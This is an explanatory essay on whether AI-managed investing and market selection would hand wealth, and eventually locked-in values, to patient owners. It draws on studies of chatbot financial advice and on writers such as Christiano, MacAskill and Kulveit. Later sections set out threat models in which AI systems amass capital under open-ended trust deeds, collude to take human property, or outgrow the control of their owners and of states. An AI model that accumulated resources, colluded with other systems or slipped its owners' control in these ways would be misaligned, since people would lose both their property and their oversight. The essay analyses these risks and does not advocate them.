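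In the lifetime simulations, GPT-5.2's advice led to so much saving that Choukhmane and colleagues could explain it only with a negative discount rate, of about −3.3 percent. The best-fitting curvature was 5.3. Google's Gemini 3 Flash and the newer GPT-5.6 Terra gave similar results. When the researchers wrote a more structured request themselves, the implied discount rate rose by about 4 percentage points, to about 1 percent. That increase is twice the gap between the patient and impatient owners in the example.

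These figures are a poor basis for predicting how AI-managed fortunes would grow under full automation, because GPT-5.2 relies on rules of thumb instead of calculating spending from a client's preferences. At a return of 30 percent, an owner with a discount rate of −3.3 percent and a curvature of 5.3 would spend 24 percent of their wealth each year, leaving it to grow by 6 percent. But more than 98 percent of the withdrawals GPT-5.2 recommended in retirement were at or below 4 percent of assets, a popular rule among financial advisers. A fortune managed by this rule would grow by at least 26 percent a year. Whether a manager followed the rule or calculated spending from preferences would therefore affect growth far more than any plausible difference in patience between its clients.

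### Default settings and the owner's voice

If managers apply the same rules to every client, clients become more alike. For example, if each owner's effective discount rate is halfway between their own rate and the manager's default, a 2-point difference between two owners shrinks to 1 point. Two fortunes that start equal then take 460 years, instead of 230, to reach a ratio of 99 to 1. Halving the differences also cuts the variance of discount rates to a quarter, so the average rate at first falls only a quarter as fast.

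The evidence suggests that a model's defaults matter a lot when clients say little. *EconEvals* added one of 36 names to the user's request, and the choice of model explained 97.9 percent of the variation in the implied interest rates, while the name made no detectable difference. This is a weak test, because a name reveals almost nothing about a person's patience. Fish and colleagues had much more information about users, who described real dilemmas in their own words. One extra point on the model's seven-point risk score made it 5.1 percentage points more likely to recommend the riskier option, compared with 3.2 for one extra point on the user's own score. The 3.2 figure is not statistically different from zero, but it is not clearly different from 5.1 either, so the model's attitude may not matter more than the user's.

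In the lifetime simulations, requests from different groups led to small differences in wealth at age 60. Wealth was 4.1 percent lower with requests from women than from men, 4.1 percent lower with requests from people who knew less about finance, and 5.7 percent lower with requests from people who had never asked AI for financial advice. Over the years from age 22 to 60, these gaps amount to less than 0.2 percentage points of growth a year. Differences between individuals within a group are probably larger.

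Part of the gap between men and women came from GPT-5.2 rather than from the clients. Choukhmane and colleagues randomly added "I am a man" or "I am a woman" to requests that did not reveal the writer's sex. In a single round of advice, the female label lowered the recommended share of diversified equities by 0.54 points, and the share was another 0.96 points lower for requests that women had written. The label's effect reflects an assumption about women, not the owner's wishes or a general taste for risk.

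Defaults and faithful execution work against each other. If the default has a weight d, the formula for thrifty families becomes

total rise in the logarithm of relative wealth = 0.6 × (1 − d)/(1 − h).

Thrifty families end up with 77 percent of the wealth if there is no AI manager and half of the difference remains each generation. A manager that preserves 90 percent of the difference but gives half the weight to its default raises their share to 95 percent. If the default gets 90 percent of the weight, their share is 65 percent, so selection is weaker than with no manager.

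Owners with strong views would probably not accept the default payout rate. If the default is 4 percent a year, someone who wants their fortune to last can choose 1 percent instead. Their fortune would then grow 3 percentage points a year faster than those of clients who keep the default, and two fortunes that started equal would reach a ratio of 99 to 1 after about 150 years. Defaults would therefore make most clients alike, but those clients could fall behind a minority who wrote their own instructions. Whoever sets the default would decide how quickly the majority falls behind.

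### Better models and private deals for large fortunes

So far, we have assumed that every client has an equally good manager. Trammell and Patel expect the rich to keep earning higher returns, partly because good investments and good advice have fixed costs. They cite Piketty's evidence that larger American university endowments earned higher returns than smaller ones between 1980 and 2010. AI could also give richer investors better advice. In *EconEvals*, models ran a simulated business that had to set prices in a changing market. The share of the maximum possible profit they earned rose by 18 percentage points for each year later they were released. An owner who could afford the newest model would have had a clear advantage over one who used last year's.

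If the best AI manager costs $100,000 a year and adds half a percentage point to annual returns, it pays for itself only for fortunes above $20 million. This barrier might not last in a fast-growing economy, since a $1 million fortune that grows 30 percent a year reaches $20 million in about 11 years. But if rich owners compete for the best models and computing power, the price could rise as fast as their wealth, and smaller fortunes would never catch up. Smaller investors could still hold the whole stock market and avoid betting against better-informed investors.

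That defence does not work for private firms, which hold 19 percent of US corporate capital. If they returned 5 points a year more than public firms, an owner who held both in proportion to their capital would earn almost 1 point a year more than somebody limited to public shares. If private firms held half of the capital, the advantage would be 2.5 points, more than the gap between the patient and impatient owners.

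Trammell and Patel give two reasons why the private share could keep rising. First, more of a firm's value lies in technology that outsiders can't easily assess, and publishing the details would help competitors. Second, firms go public to reach more investors, which is hardly worth the cost if a few people own nearly everything. On the other hand, AI might make private firms easier to value, or pool small savings cheaply enough to buy into them. Trammell and Patel think the gap in returns is unlikely to disappear entirely.

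When returns rise with wealth, selection favors owners who start with more. Suppose each tenfold increase in a fortune adds half a point to its yearly return. A fortune 100 times as large as another then grows 1 point a year faster. This advantage increases as the gap widens, and the ratio reaches 10,000 to 1 after about 320 years. A patient owner who gains 2 points a year by spending less will still catch up with a rival 100 times richer if a tenfold difference in wealth adds less than 1 point to returns, but never if it adds more.

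Luck could matter as much as starting wealth. *If all invested dollars are managed by agents, will competition consolidate*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that equally capable AI investors would mostly agree on which opportunities are good. Starting capital, early access to the best models and lucky first choices would then decide who got ahead. The company whose capital grew fastest would buy or outcompete the rest, because an AI-run firm would not become sloppy as it grew. The leading AI companies would have a head start, since they use their own models first.

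The argument about a single conglomerate is about companies, not owners. People who held shares in every competitor would earn the average market return whichever company won. Those who had bet on a single company would do much better or much worse, as the essay says. Such luck favours no trait on average, but it can still change which traits the owners of most wealth have. If one lucky fortune grew from almost nothing to half of all wealth while the others kept their sizes relative to one another, the wealth-weighted average discount rate would move halfway to that owner's. Among thousands of similar fortunes, such accidents would largely cancel out, but among a handful they could outweigh centuries of selection.

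## Which values go with the winning traits

Values affect market selection only through how owners save and invest. Which values come to control most of the capital therefore depends on which motives keep people investing for a very long time, even after they become rich.

### Five motives for saving

The table compares owners with different preferences who live entirely on their capital. The discount rates and curvatures are illustrative. Under the consumption growth rule, an owner's wealth grows at (return − discount rate)/curvature, and the owner spends the rest of the return.

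| What the owner wants | Discount rate | Curvature | Yearly spending at a 5% return | Yearly spending at a 30% return | When the owner stops investing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal comfort | 3% | 2 | 4% of wealth | 16.5% of wealth | In old age, or once life is comfortable |
| Status | 3% | 1 | 3% | 3% | When admiration requires a display |
| Comfort for descendants | 2.4% | 2 | 3.7% | 16.2% | When the heirs seem secure |
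| The spread of a faith | 0.5% | 1 | 0.5% | 0.5% | When the mission needs the money |
| As many happy lives as possible | 0.1% | 0 | Nothing | Nothing | When the return falls below 0.1% |

Someone who wants only personal comfort has no use for money after death, and each added comfort is worth less to them than the last. Living much longer would lower their discount rate but would not change the curvature of their utility function, which is how quickly added comforts lose value. In a fast-growing economy, curvature matters more than the discount rate.

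Status works differently because it depends on being ahead of others. If each doubling of the lead pleases the owner as much as the last, curvature is exactly 1, however rich everybody becomes. But people have to see a fortune to admire it, and making it visible can require spending it. A founder who spends half of a fortune on a museum falls as far behind as one who spends an extra 3 percent a year for 23 years. Someone who always wanted another monument, and was willing to wait so they could build more, would behave like the owner in the last row.

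Love of one's family is a weak motive for accumulation. The discount rate in the table comes from Rogers's *Evolution of Time Preference by Natural Selection* (1994). A child carries half of a parent's genes, so Rogers reasoned that natural selection should lead parents to value a benefit to a child half as much as the same benefit to themselves. Halving the value every 28.9 years, the generation length in his data, gives a rate of 2.4 percent a year. Rogers also predicted real interest rates of about 2 percent, but Robson and Szentes (2008), in *Evolution of time preference by natural selection*, showed that this prediction does not follow, so the 2.4 percent rate is only a rough guide. Actual parents may care less about their heirs than this rate implies. Trammell and Patel cite an estimate that about half of the money people leave to heirs is what remained because they died sooner than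 they had planned for. Heirs enjoy the same comforts as their parents, so curvature is no lower either. A person who wanted as many descendants as possible would be an exception, because more money could always support more of them.

A church or a political movement does not die, and under its doctrine believers in 500 years may matter as much as believers today. Its influence depends on outspending its rivals, so curvature is again close to 1.

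The last owner is a total utilitarian, who judges an outcome by adding up the wellbeing of everyone who ever lives. If money can create happy lives at a constant cost, the millionth life is worth as much as the first, so curvature is zero. This owner discounts the future only for the chance that some disaster destroys everything. It would save more than any of the other owners, but its zero curvature would also tempt it to take ruinous risks.

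If each starts with as much wealth as the utilitarian and the return is 30 percent, the comfort-seeker and the devoted parent each fall to 1 percent of their combined wealth with the utilitarian within about 28 years. The same decline takes the status-seeker 153 years and the faith about 920.

### Christiano's case for patient values

In *Why might the future be good?* (2013), the AI researcher Paul Christiano drew an optimistic conclusion from this kind of selection. He argued that evolution does not favour selfishness as such, because anyone who cares about the distant future has a reason to gather and defend resources, whether they want to fill the universe with happy people or with copies of themselves. Selection rewards patience, so he expected the most influential people in a thousand years to be those who cared today about what happens then. Wishes about one's own near future would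 lose influence, and people's moral views about the long run would remain.

Christiano has also described a simple model of this process that tracks the share of resources held under each set of values, rather than by each person. Some values favor investing everything, and others favor spending. The spenders' share falls until owners with extremely patient values hold nearly all resources. The shares then stop changing because every remaining owner invests everything.

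Selection favors patient values over impatient ones, but starting wealth and luck determine which patient values end up with the most wealth. Suppose patient values start with 1 percent of all wealth and spend nothing, while everyone else spends 3 percent of their wealth a year. The patient values hold half of all wealth after 153 years and 99 percent after 306. If a religious order owned three-quarters of the patient wealth at the start and a group of utilitarians owned the rest, their shares of the patient wealth would be the same at the end.

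Christiano acknowledges that the model does not fit history. People have been the most important resource, and nobody owns the next generation or decides what it will believe. Even a foundation that outlives its founder has to hire staff, whose values gradually replace the founder's. He expects machines to remove this obstacle, because whoever produces them can own them and shape what they do.

His optimism also depends on the surviving values being good. He guessed that if patient people bargained successfully, the result would be perhaps ten times worse than what he would choose himself, and probably not a thousand times worse. *Should we expect the future to be good*, a critique of his argument, argues that religious and political fanatics also care about the distant future. Suppose tolerant altruists own 10 percent of all wealth and spend 1 percent of their holdings a year, zealots own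 2 percent and spend nothing, and everyone else spends 4 percent of their holdings a year. The altruists' share rises to just over half after about 120 years, then shrinks as the zealots overtake them and reach 99 percent after 620 years.

The critique adds that altruists who care about the long run may hesitate to act on a large scale, because they worry about making things worse and doubt their own moral views. Hesitation does little harm to a fortune, since selection favors those who leave their money invested. It is a bigger handicap in politics or war, where a group can gain power by acting first.

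### Copying a rival's strategy

If values do not affect how fast a fortune can grow, any owner can keep up with a rival by doing what the rival does. Christiano (2019), in *The strategy-stealing assumption*, applied this idea to AI systems whose goals differ from people's. He assumed that for any strategy such a system could use to gain long-run influence, a similarly sized group of people has an analogous strategy that would gain about as much. The name comes from game theory, where some proofs suppose that one player takes over the opponent's winning strategy.

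Suppose people own 99 percent of all capital and such an AI system owns 1 percent. If people save and invest as the system does, they keep their 99 percent. If they earn the same return but spend 3 percent of their wealth a year while the system spends nothing, their share falls to half of all capital after 153 years. The assumption is about what people could do, so it does not guarantee that they will do it.

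In the discussion below the post, the researcher Wei Dai objected, among other things, that influence gained later may not be worth much if what people really want depends on acting early. Dai also raised the problem of people who care little about the long run. Christiano suggested considering only people's long-term preferences, so that more patient AI systems would get a one-time advantage but no lasting one. Dai answered that people might wish, on reflection, that they had cared more about the long run, and that even a one-time loss could remove much of the future's value.

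His most serious objection is that people make mistakes, and AI systems that defer to them will carry those mistakes out. People may also be unable to copy a strategy that is too complex for them to understand. Christiano replied that they need not follow the details, because they can ask an AI system to gather flexible influence for them and leave them in control of it. This reply works better for investing than for most things, since an owner can hold a share of the whole market without understanding any company in it. Christiano also conceded that people may hand their resources to AI systems with bad goals because doing so seems wise at the time.

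Copying also fails if AI systems serve some goals better than others. For example, a fund's growth is easier to measure than the wisdom of its owner's grandchildren. Owners with easily measured goals would then get better service, and their share of wealth would grow even if everyone were equally patient.

### Whether appetites for capital run out

In June 2026 Patel discussed these questions on his podcast with Trammell and Alex Imas, an economist at Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago. Imas expects people to keep valuing goods and services partly because a human was involved. In one of his experiments, people offered more for an art print made by a person than for one made by AI. When there were 500 copies, the price of the human print fell a lot, while that of the AI print did not change.

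Trammell pointed out that a taste for human company does not by itself affect who becomes rich. Someone who wants a human therapist and someone who is happy with an AI should save about equally if they tire of additional capital equally quickly. But people who do not run out of uses for capital, for example because they want to explore the universe or vastly enlarge their own minds, will save more than people who do, and will end up with most of the wealth. Since they spend it on machine-made things, capital's share of all income then approaches one.

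Imas replied that appetites usually run out and people pursue wealth largely to win admiration. Great industrialists made their money and then built libraries. He also argued that if most people have all the machines they want, returns fall, so the rich have less reason to invest and will consume more.

In Trammell's account of prices, the return on an investment depends on the good used to measure it. Suppose one robot can build itself into 100 robots in a year, while the number of ballet dancers stays the same. If a robot's price in ballet tickets falls by 99 percent, the return is 9,900 percent measured in robots and zero measured in tickets. A ballet lover then has little reason to postpone spending, while someone who wants robots has a strong reason to. Low returns therefore do not stop selection, because they slow the growth of both fortunes equally and the ballet lover still spends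 more. Trammell agreed, when Patel asked, that a titan who always wants more robots would also help to keep their price up.

Imas also argued that evolution may favour people who dislike replacing human contact with AI, because they are more likely to find a partner and have children than people who are content with a machine. This could well change what most people are like, but having more children only divides a family's fortune into smaller parts. Trammell added that slow reproduction may not matter to people who can live forever. In their essay, Trammell and Patel argue that if governments permanently capped the ratio of the highest income to the median, this could leave the future to the people with the highest birthrates after all.

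Imas accepted that the argument is right for anyone who wants to accumulate wealth for its own sake, but he thinks people rarely have such preferences. When the others suggested that a few such people might be enough, he had no answer. Arithmetic supports their suggestion. If people who always want more capital start with a thousandth of all wealth and spend nothing, while everybody else spends 3 percent a year, they own half after 230 years. If everybody else spends 16.5 percent, like the comfort-seeker at a 30 percent return, it takes 42 years.

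Such people have existed before and have not taken over. Trammell blames heirs who squandered fortunes and foundations that spent them. Patel adds that owning a slice of the whole economy was very hard before index funds existed, and a family that missed the few companies responsible for most of the growth fell behind. The libraries are weak evidence for Imas's view, because every industrialist who built one knew he was going to die, and we don't know how someone with no such deadline would behave.

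### AI systems and firms that accumulate

An owner that wants growth for its own sake need not be human. Patel argued that selection among firms run by AI would favour those that grow, and that few of them are likely to have a taste for human services. His extreme example is a von Neumann probe, a spacecraft that uses material from each solar system it reaches to build copies of itself, which then travel to others. Imas agreed, saying he saw no reason to expect a fully autonomous AI to prefer dealing with people.

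Shareholders' wealth can grow more slowly than the firm they own. Suppose a firm reinvests everything and grows 30 percent a year, while its shareholders sell shares worth 3 percent of their wealth each year to live on. Their wealth grows by 27 percent, and the shares they sell pass to people who save more. In Patel's example, Mark Zuckerberg could have Meta pay out its profits and spend his part, but he prefers to have the company build data centres. He grows richer relative to other shareholders because of his own restraint in spending, not because Meta reinvests.

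An AI system could accumulate wealth on its own account only if no owner could demand the money. That might happen if the law let AI systems own property, or if a trust deed told an AI manager to maximise the fund's assets and named nobody who could ever withdraw them. Such a system would not have to provide for old age or heirs, so it would spend only on things it valued besides growth. A system that valued such things, for example art or companionship, would accumulate more slowly than one that valued only growth. The trust deed is the more troubling case because it could happen through a badly written instruction alone, even if the law on personhood stayed the same and the AI had no goals of its own.

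### Winning without spending

The owners who do best at this kind of selection may never use what they win. If a total utilitarian earns 30 percent a year, waiting another year always pays for about 30 percent more happy lives, because the chance of losing everything reduces this gain by only a tenth of a percentage point. So as long as the return stays high, the utilitarian keeps postponing and creates no happy lives, despite caring about them more than other owners do.

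Blume and Easley define survival by consumption, so an owner who never spends counts as having vanished even while owning nearly everything. Suppose such owners hold 99 percent of all wealth, comfort-seekers hold the rest, and the return is 30 percent. The comfort-seekers spend 16.5 percent of their wealth, which is about half a percent of the economy's income. The rest of the income goes into more machines. So everything people consume in that economy reflects the values of the comfort-seekers, who have lost the competition for wealth.

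The savers' values begin to matter when they stop investing and start spending. Physical limits would eventually push the return down, and the utilitarian would then have an enormous fortune to spend on creating happy lives. Until then, an heir, trustee or AI manager might change the plan. An owner who mistrusts them enough should spend earlier. But if the cost per life is constant and the return is 30 percent a year, spending now is better than waiting only if the yearly chance of losing the fortune exceeds about 23 percent.

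The economist Robin Hanson describes the opposite choice in *On Evolved Values* (2021). People can use their resources to pursue what they value now, but must then accept that tendencies like theirs will make up a declining fraction of future behaviour. This is a loss only to people who care about that fraction. A donor who spends an entire fortune on malaria nets will have no share of future wealth, but the nets save children's lives no matter who owns the capital later.

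### Patient egoists and patient altruists

A person who wants to enjoy a trillion years of life and a person who wants a trillion other people to exist may hold the same portfolio and spend the same amount, in which case market competition favors neither. This is a problem for the hopeful reading of Christiano's argument, which he stated mostly in terms of altruists and egoists. *Should we expect the future to be good* restates the argument as a contest between people who care about the long run and people who do not, because his first premise, that those who care most about the future will gain influence over it, would be much less plausible as a claim about altruists.

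Their shared habits reveal little about what either will do in the end. Similarly, nearly everyone today values wealth, health and autonomy, but Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* argues that this does not show that people share deeper values, because these goods serve many different goals.

Altruists have two advantages over egoists today. An egoist's interests end at death, and one person can enjoy only so much, while an altruist can always help or create somebody else. Both advantages depend on present biology. An egoist who expected to live indefinitely and could keep enlarging their own mind would have a low discount rate and a utility function with low curvature, like a utilitarian. Medicine and technology could therefore make selection favour altruism less than it seems to now.

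Many altruists would not be patient investors. Suppose saving a life costs $5,000 today and 10 percent more each year, because the cheapest opportunities disappear first. At a 5 percent return, $5,000 grows to $5,250 in a year, but saving a life then costs $5,500. A donor who values every life equally, whenever it is lived, should therefore give immediately. Only altruists whose goals stay cheap, such as creating new minds, have a reason to wait. Selection would then shift wealth from those who relieve existing suffering to those who want a larger future population, although both may be equally unselfish.

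### Why evolution did not make people patient

Natural selection has not made humans extremely patient, though one might expect it to have if patience wins in the long run. *Evolutionary origins of temporal discounting* (Villmoare, Klein and colleagues, 2024) describes a preference for quick rewards that is largely the same across animal species.

Robson and Samuelson (2008) explain in *The Evolution of Time Preference with Aggregate Uncertainty* that when each individual's risk of death is independent of everybody else's, people evolve a discount rate equal to the population's growth rate plus its mortality rate. A parent who postpones a birth by a year may die before it happens, and the rest of the population grows in the meantime, so evolution favors the delay only if it brings enough extra births to make up for both losses. They cite estimates that hunter-gatherers' yearly mortality ranged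 from 1 percent at age ten to 4 percent at age sixty and that the population hardly grew over two million years. This suggests discount rates of 1 to 4 percent, but studies of people today have found rates as high as 12 to 20 percent.

Shared disasters can explain part of the difference. Suppose 1 percent of people die in an ordinary year, and a drought or epidemic kills 90 percent about once a century. Mortality then averages 1.9 percent a year. But long-run growth depends on the average logarithm of survival, which a single disaster year lowers sharply, just as volatility slows the growth of a portfolio. If the disaster strikes all ages equally and the population is stable in the long run, the evolved discount rate is 3.3 percent. A rate of 12 percent would require such a disaster about every 20 years, with the population growing by more than 11 percent a year in between, which no human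 population could do. Shared risk is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation.

These results do not contradict the claim that patient owners win, because an animal that reproduces early is reinvesting. Its children have children of their own, while money spent on a holiday produces no further money. In both cases, selection favours whatever grows fastest in the long run. *The Evolutionary Basis of Time Preference* (Robson, Szentes and Iantchev, 2012) also allows parents to pass resources to their offspring, and finds that this may make the young "too impatient" and the old "too patient".

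Past economies did not reward the highest possible saving. *Natural selection and saving* (Collins, 2013) describes a 1990 finding by the economists Ingemar Hansson and Charles Stuart that selection favours the golden-rule saving rate, the one that gives the highest lasting consumption per person, and that people in Western countries save less than this. Saving more than the golden-rule rate is wasteful because the extra equipment costs more to maintain than it produces. In a standard model where capital always earns a fixed share of income, the golden-rule rate equals that share, so a family line does best by saving 40 percent when capital earns 40 percent of income. As the capital share approaches 100 percent, so does the best saving rate.

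Hardly anyone has inherited the instincts that would succeed in such an economy. Owners with discount rates near zero would have to get those rates from a doctrine, a legal arrangement or a machine, all of which can spread much faster than genes.

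## Whether dominance in wealth becomes lock-in of values

Lock-in is a stronger condition than dominance in wealth, because it requires that the values that steer the future be very hard to change. Even if patient owners came to hold 99 percent of all capital, a later generation could tax them, seize their property or persuade them to care about something else.

### From dominance to lock-in

In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman define a feature of the world as locked in when uncertainty about its long-run outcome falls sharply. Values become locked in when powerful people or AI systems could earlier have adopted many different ones and can now adopt only a few. The philosopher William MacAskill uses this definition in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), though he notes that there is no sharp line between lock-in and a strong influence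 on the future. *What is lock-in?* lists stricter definitions, including one Riedel proposed in 2021 that requires the world order to have a single decision-maker at the top, which must be an AI whose values never change.

By the 2022 definition, lock-in can come long before dominance, as soon as nobody can interrupt the process leading to it. Suppose everybody knew that the law, the markets and the habits of the two owners with discount rates of 1 and 3 percent would never change. The patient owner would then be certain to dominate eventually, even while holding only 1 percent of the wealth.

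Dominance in wealth leads to lock-in of values only if selection runs long enough to concentrate wealth, the winners keep the same values, the law goes on protecting their property, and their wealth gives them control over what happens. If each of these four premises had a 60 percent chance of holding, independently of the others, all four would hold in 13 percent of cases. Jan Kulveit, an AI researcher who has criticised Trammell and Patel's essay, does the same calculation for ten assumptions in *Post-AGI economics as if nothing ever happens* (2026) and gets 0.6 percent. But the four premises are not independent. A government that could protect property for centuries could probably also enforce a founder's instructions for centuries, which makes it more likely that all four hold.

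### How long selection has

Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* sets out an argument that each owner's share of wealth would freeze once AI does all the work. Nobody could then rise by founding a company, and if everybody had equally good AI advisers, every fortune would earn the same return. The step from equal returns to fixed shares ignores differences in spending, so shares would stay fixed only if something stopped wealth from changing hands.

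MacAskill describes how dominance in wealth might lock in values. If defending territory became much easier than attacking it, the first owner of a star system could keep it indefinitely. The most powerful groups at the time would get most of the stars under a rule of finders keepers, and the richest bidders would get most of them in an auction. Sending small spacecraft to every star system in the galaxy would take no more than minutes or hours of the sun's total energy output, so he thinks this division could come surprisingly soon after AI begins to speed up technology.

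Suppose that patient owners hold 10 percent of all wealth when full automation begins. Their wealth then grows either 2 or 12 points a year faster than other people's, as in the earlier examples where owners spend a fixed fraction of wealth or save a fixed fraction of income. Some years later there is an auction in which everybody bids everything they own, and nobody can resell what they buy. The table shows what share of the auctioned goods the patient owners get.

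| Years until the auction | Share if wealth grows 2 points faster | Share if wealth grows 12 points faster |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 10 | 12% | 27% |
| 30 | 17% | 80% |
| 100 | 45% | over 99.9% |
| 340 | 99% | over 99.9% |

If a more patient owner's wealth grows 2 percentage points a year faster, it takes 115 years to catch up with an owner who starts ten times richer. Catching up with the owner of a stake in an AI company that rose a hundredfold relative to everything else would take 230 years. If the stars were divided up within a few decades, starting wealth and luck would therefore matter much more than patience, unless owners kept saving fixed fractions of enormous incomes.

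The ban on resale matters in this example because without it, impatient owners would sell some of their stars to pay for consumption, and patient owners would keep gaining. MacAskill expects some trade and gifts, but thinks the final allocation would still depend heavily on the initial one. Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Dos Capital*, a critique of Trammell and Patel's essay, that trade might be slow because nothing travels faster than light and moving anything valuable between distant stars would take huge amounts of energy.

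A freeze could also start with a short period of security. A government that is secure for ten years can use that time to secure the next twenty, and then use those twenty to secure the next forty. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". It works only if the risk of losing power falls from one period to the next. If the risk is 10 percent in every period, the government has a 35 percent chance of surviving the first ten periods, which add up to about 10,000 years, and the chance keeps falling towards zero after that. If the risk starts at 10 percent and halves each period, the government has an 81 percent chance of lasting forever.

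### Whether the winners' values stay the same

Owners have long tried to control what their heirs do with family wealth. Under a fee tail, each heir could use the family's land but not sell it, until most Western countries abolished the arrangement one or two centuries ago. Family trusts now do something similar. Trammell and Patel expect AI to strengthen such arrangements, since it may be much easier to commit an AI system to a policy than to commit a person to one.

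Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman explain how a government could use AI to preserve a constitution, and a private foundation could copy much of the method. The government would train an AI system to understand the constitution and try to enforce it, give it the power to do so, and store copies in many places. As the working systems learned and changed, the government would reload the original to check whether they still followed the constitution. MacAskill compares this to calling up the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution, instead of leaving it to the Supreme Court. A foundation could likewise ask an old copy of its AI manager whether a new grant fits the founder's wishes, long after the last trustee who knew the founder had died.

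AI trustees would remove the gradual staff turnover that has pulled foundations away from their founders' aims. But a foundation, unlike a government, cannot enforce its own deed. Legislatures abolished fee tails and could abolish AI trustees too, so private lock-in lasts only as long as lawmakers allow it.

Some owners may need neither heirs nor trustees. MacAskill imagines Stalin in the 1950s uploading his mind, or training an AI to imitate him, and then filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. A private owner who lived for thousands of years would keep control of a fortune without needing copies. Long life alone does not fix anybody's values, since people change their minds even within an ordinary lifetime. But MacAskill thinks people will eventually be able to edit their own beliefs and preferences. A zealot might choose never to doubt again and to want to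 keep that certainty, which would make the choice hard to undo.

The next generation could be equally predictable. Most new minds would probably be AI systems, whose makers choose their preferences, and parents may one day be able to choose their children's. The physicist Max Planck suggested that science advances because scientists with old views die and younger ones replace them. If moral views improve in the same way, people who design their successors to agree with them could end that improvement.

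Without such tools, values could drift faster than selection works. Suppose that in each 30-year generation, 10 percent of the patient owners' wealth passes to people who are just as patient but care about other things. A 2-point gap takes 230 years to turn equal fortunes into a 99-to-1 split. In that time, 55 percent of the patient owners' wealth would change its purpose, and selection would not reverse this. If AI trustees cut the drift to 1 percent per generation, only 7 percent would change purpose.

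Owners could also hand down a procedure for revising their values instead of a list of values. MacAskill counts this as a way for values to persist. Under the 2022 definition, such values could change greatly and still be locked in, if the choice of procedure had already narrowed down where they would end up.

### Whether people keep their property

Mowshowitz argues that Trammell and Patel tacitly assume that people will remain the main owners of capital and invest sensibly while surrounded by far more capable minds. They also assume, he says, that property rights will hold forever and on any scale, up to whole galaxies. If all of this is true, he writes, their conclusion about inequality is "basic math". He thinks it unwise to expect that, and points out that the heavy wealth taxes the essay recommends are themselves a mild violation of property rights. He also quotes the AI researcher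 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who compares human property claims against a superintelligent AI to waving an index card marked "I OWN YOU" at the sea.

Kulveit points out that owning something often means that a state or a company keeps an entry in a database and that the state is able and willing to enforce it. Selection takes long enough that even a small risk of a general seizure adds up. If the risk is 1 percent a year, the chance of getting through 230 years without a seizure is 10 percent. At 0.1 percent a year, it is 79 percent.

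People could also lose their share of the economy without anyone seizing it. In *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, the AI researcher Beren Millidge compares human owners in an AI economy to the landowning aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution. The aristocrats owned most of the capital and controlled politics when industry began to need enormous investment, yet within 100 to 200 years they had become minor figures, in many countries without violence. Their capital was land, while the new wealth came from factories, railways and canals. They could in principle have sold their land and invested across the whole economy, but much of the growth went to new firms whose founders started with a small loan, reinvested their profits and never needed outside shareholders.

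Millidge expects AI systems to play the part of the industrialists. Owners cannot tell how productive a new kind of business will be, so they cannot charge exactly what their capital is worth to the system that uses it. The system keeps some of the gain and reinvests it. How quickly this matters depends on how much it keeps. If newcomers capture half of all the value that growth adds, and the original owners keep everything they already had, the original owners' share falls by a quarter each time the economy doubles. It reaches 1 percent after 16 doublings, which takes about 42 years at 30 percent growth. If newcomers capture only a hundredth of the added value, the same fall takes about 2,400 years. Millidge thinks incumbents today probably capture less than half of new value, so the faster figure is closer to his view.

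One weakness of the comparison is that the industrialists were people and could own their factories. An AI system that the law does not recognise as an owner earns money for somebody else, and wealth that leaks from old human owners to new ones does not reduce the human share. *How to Count AIs* (2026) relies on this point in defending the A-corp, a legal form in which people own a corporation that an AI runs. If the AI's private goals differed from the owner's, the owner would not be inclined to let it spend the corporation's assets on them. Millidge himself sees little commercial reason to build independent agents rather than obedient ones. He thinks independent agents are more likely to arise by mistake, through hostile people, or because owners gradually grant more autonomy.

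Some writers propose giving AI systems property rights to make humans safer. Salib and Goldstein (2026) use game-theoretic models to argue that present law puts humans and AI systems in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does best by permanently disabling the other first, whatever the other does. They argue that letting AI systems make contracts and hold property, as corporations already can, would give both sides something to lose. Guive Assadi, in *The case for AI property rights*, adds that seizing property is unattractive even to those who could easily do it, because everyone then fears being the next victim.

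Assadi's argument assumes that AI systems would see the seizure of human property as a threat to their own. Mowshowitz doubts this, and thinks AI systems might agree to take what people own while respecting each other's property, as has happened to other groups that had wealth but little power. He also expects AI systems that could own capital to end up with all of it even if they never seized human property, because the best returns would go to systems instructed to seek them. If Assadi is right about seizure and Mowshowitz is right about returns, property rights for AI systems would protect what people own while reducing its share of total wealth.

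### Owning capital and commanding force

Owners do not control everything they own. Millidge observes that a company's managers understand it far better than its shareholders do, and that an investor who holds a little of every company has little reason to monitor any one of them. AI managers that think faster and coordinate better would widen this gap between ownership and control. People might therefore lose practical control of the economy long before they lost legal ownership of it.

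Control over force matters more than wealth, because force protects ownership. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that states serve their citizens partly because they need them. Citizens pay taxes and staff the offices, courts and armies, and soldiers can refuse an order to fire on a crowd. States that live on oil revenue depend less on their citizens and tend to be less responsive to them. If AI systems produced most taxable income, ran the administration and did the policing, every state could come to resemble an oil state, and there would be no soldiers who might refuse orders. The essay *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* makes a similar argument, predicting that AI that replaces labour will entrench existing powers and weaken society's reasons to care about people.

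Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people grow richer while the economy increasingly serves purposes that have nothing to do with them. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs, for example because AI systems outbid them for land and energy. Owning capital would protect people from the second outcome only if the state continued to enforce their property rights.

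Trammell and Patel think democracy could survive the loss of labour's value. In their view, real power can come from being necessary for production or from being able to cause destruction, and many people might have the power to destroy even after production no longer needs them. Society might have to maintain this power deliberately, just as people who no longer do physical work go to the gym. Kulveit replied in a comment on their essay that engineered viruses threaten people far more than they threaten a state that runs on machines. If people could threaten the state this way, it would have a reason to keep its population small and closely guarded. His reply seems right about viruses, but people could have other kinds of leverage, such as control over the machines the state runs on.

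*How to Count AIs* argues that people will still be able to vote and regulate AI, so the remedies are political. Kulveit and colleagues answer that elections might continue while politicians rely on AI systems to tell them which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing law means. But *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that accounts of gradual disempowerment like theirs assume that AI keeps progressing without interruption while people lose influence. If that loss of influence damaged the institutions on which progress depends, progress might stop, and such a collapse would also break up fortunes.

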